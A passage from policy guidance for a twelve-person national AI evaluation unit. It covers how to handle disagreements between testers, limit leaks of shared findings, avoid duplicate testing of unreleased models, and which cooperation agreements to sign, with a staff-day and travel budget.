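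The units should tell ministers about a serious disagreement on the first day and give a date by which they expect to explain it. Two weeks is usually enough to compare test set-ups. If the units still disagree, they should publish both results and the likely reason for the difference, rather than a compromise figure that neither test produced.

Some apparent conflicts between the AI Office and a national unit arise because they are answering different questions. The AI Office may conclude that a developer complies with the AI Act while the unit warns that the developer's model endangers the country's waterworks. Both can be right, because the Act does not require a model to be harmless to every old control system. The unit should explain this in its note, or the developer will cite the AI Office's conclusion to dispute the warning.

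### Leaks, free riding and repeated requests

Every additional partner increases the risk of a leak. If each body that receives a secret had a hypothetical 2 percent chance of leaking it, the overall risk would be about 6 percent with three recipients and 18 percent with ten. A unit should therefore share details only with the few bodies that can act on them, and give the rest a general warning. It can trace a leak more easily if it numbers each copy and keeps a list of readers.

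Free riding is a smaller problem than it seems, because it costs the British institute nothing extra when another government reads its published results. It becomes a problem when every government waits for another to run the test, or when a unit asks for unpublished results but never offers any. A small unit could promise its partners at least one useful contribution a year, such as a test in its own language or anonymous data on how quickly its hospitals install updates. If it cannot manage that, it should rely on public results instead of taking a seat among the partners.

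Duplicate testing burdens developers most. If eight national units each ask for five days with an unreleased model, the developer's engineers have to support 40 days of testing, and confidential information could leak from eight places. The units would do better to choose one lead tester for each model, collect their questions beforehand and share the results under a single set of confidentiality rules. The developer has to agree to this, so each voluntary access agreement should name the partners that may see the findings.

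A joint request also has drawbacks. If a developer refuses the lead tester, it refuses all eight countries, and the lead may put its own questions first. The partners can rotate the lead role and keep their ordinary accounts with several developers. They should not ask the AI Office to make the request, because a voluntary test would then look like the first step of an investigation.

### Agreements and costs for a unit of twelve

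A unit of this size can manage with five agreements, of which the first two are the most urgent.

| Agreement | What it should settle |
|---|---|
| Protocol with the market surveillance authority | Who calls whom in an urgent case, what the unit may pass on, and how quickly the authority contacts Brussels |
| Exchange of letters with the AI Office | A named contact on each side, a secure channel, and advance notice of planned evaluations where possible |
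| Memorandum with one large institute | Access to tests and unpublished results, and rules on passing them to ministers |
| Memorandum with one or two neighbours | Division of tests, acceptance of results, staff exchange and a procedure for disagreements |
| Government agreement on classified information | Protection of secrets and recognition of clearances, if the partner states do not already have one |

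The unit's head can negotiate most of these, but the last one needs the foreign ministry or the security services and may take much longer. The unit should therefore check in its first month which agreements its government already has. It should also practise the protocol once a year with an invented case, to find problems such as nobody knowing what to do when the authority's contact person is on holiday.

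The illustrative plan for a twelve-person unit sets aside 150 working days a year for contacts with other bodies and developers. The table below accounts for 80 of those days. These figures, like the earlier ones, are rough guesses.

| Task | Working days a year | Trips |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing the AI Board representative and working with the AI Office | 15 | 4 |
| Market surveillance authority, including one exercise | 15 | 0 |
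| International Network | 20 | 6 |
| Two or three partner units | 20 | 8 |
| Maintaining shared tests | 10 | 2 |
| **Total** | **80** | **20** |

At an average of about €780 per working day of staff time and €1,300 per trip, this comes to just under €90,000 a year, which the staff and travel budget already covers. A joint test would replace one of the four planned rounds, so it would need little extra money, though agreeing on the method with partners might take another ten to twenty days.

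That leaves only 70 days for developers and the country's other agencies. If staff spend more than about 100 days a year on foreign partners, the head should check whether each of the last three international meetings changed the unit's tests or advice, and stop attending those that did not.
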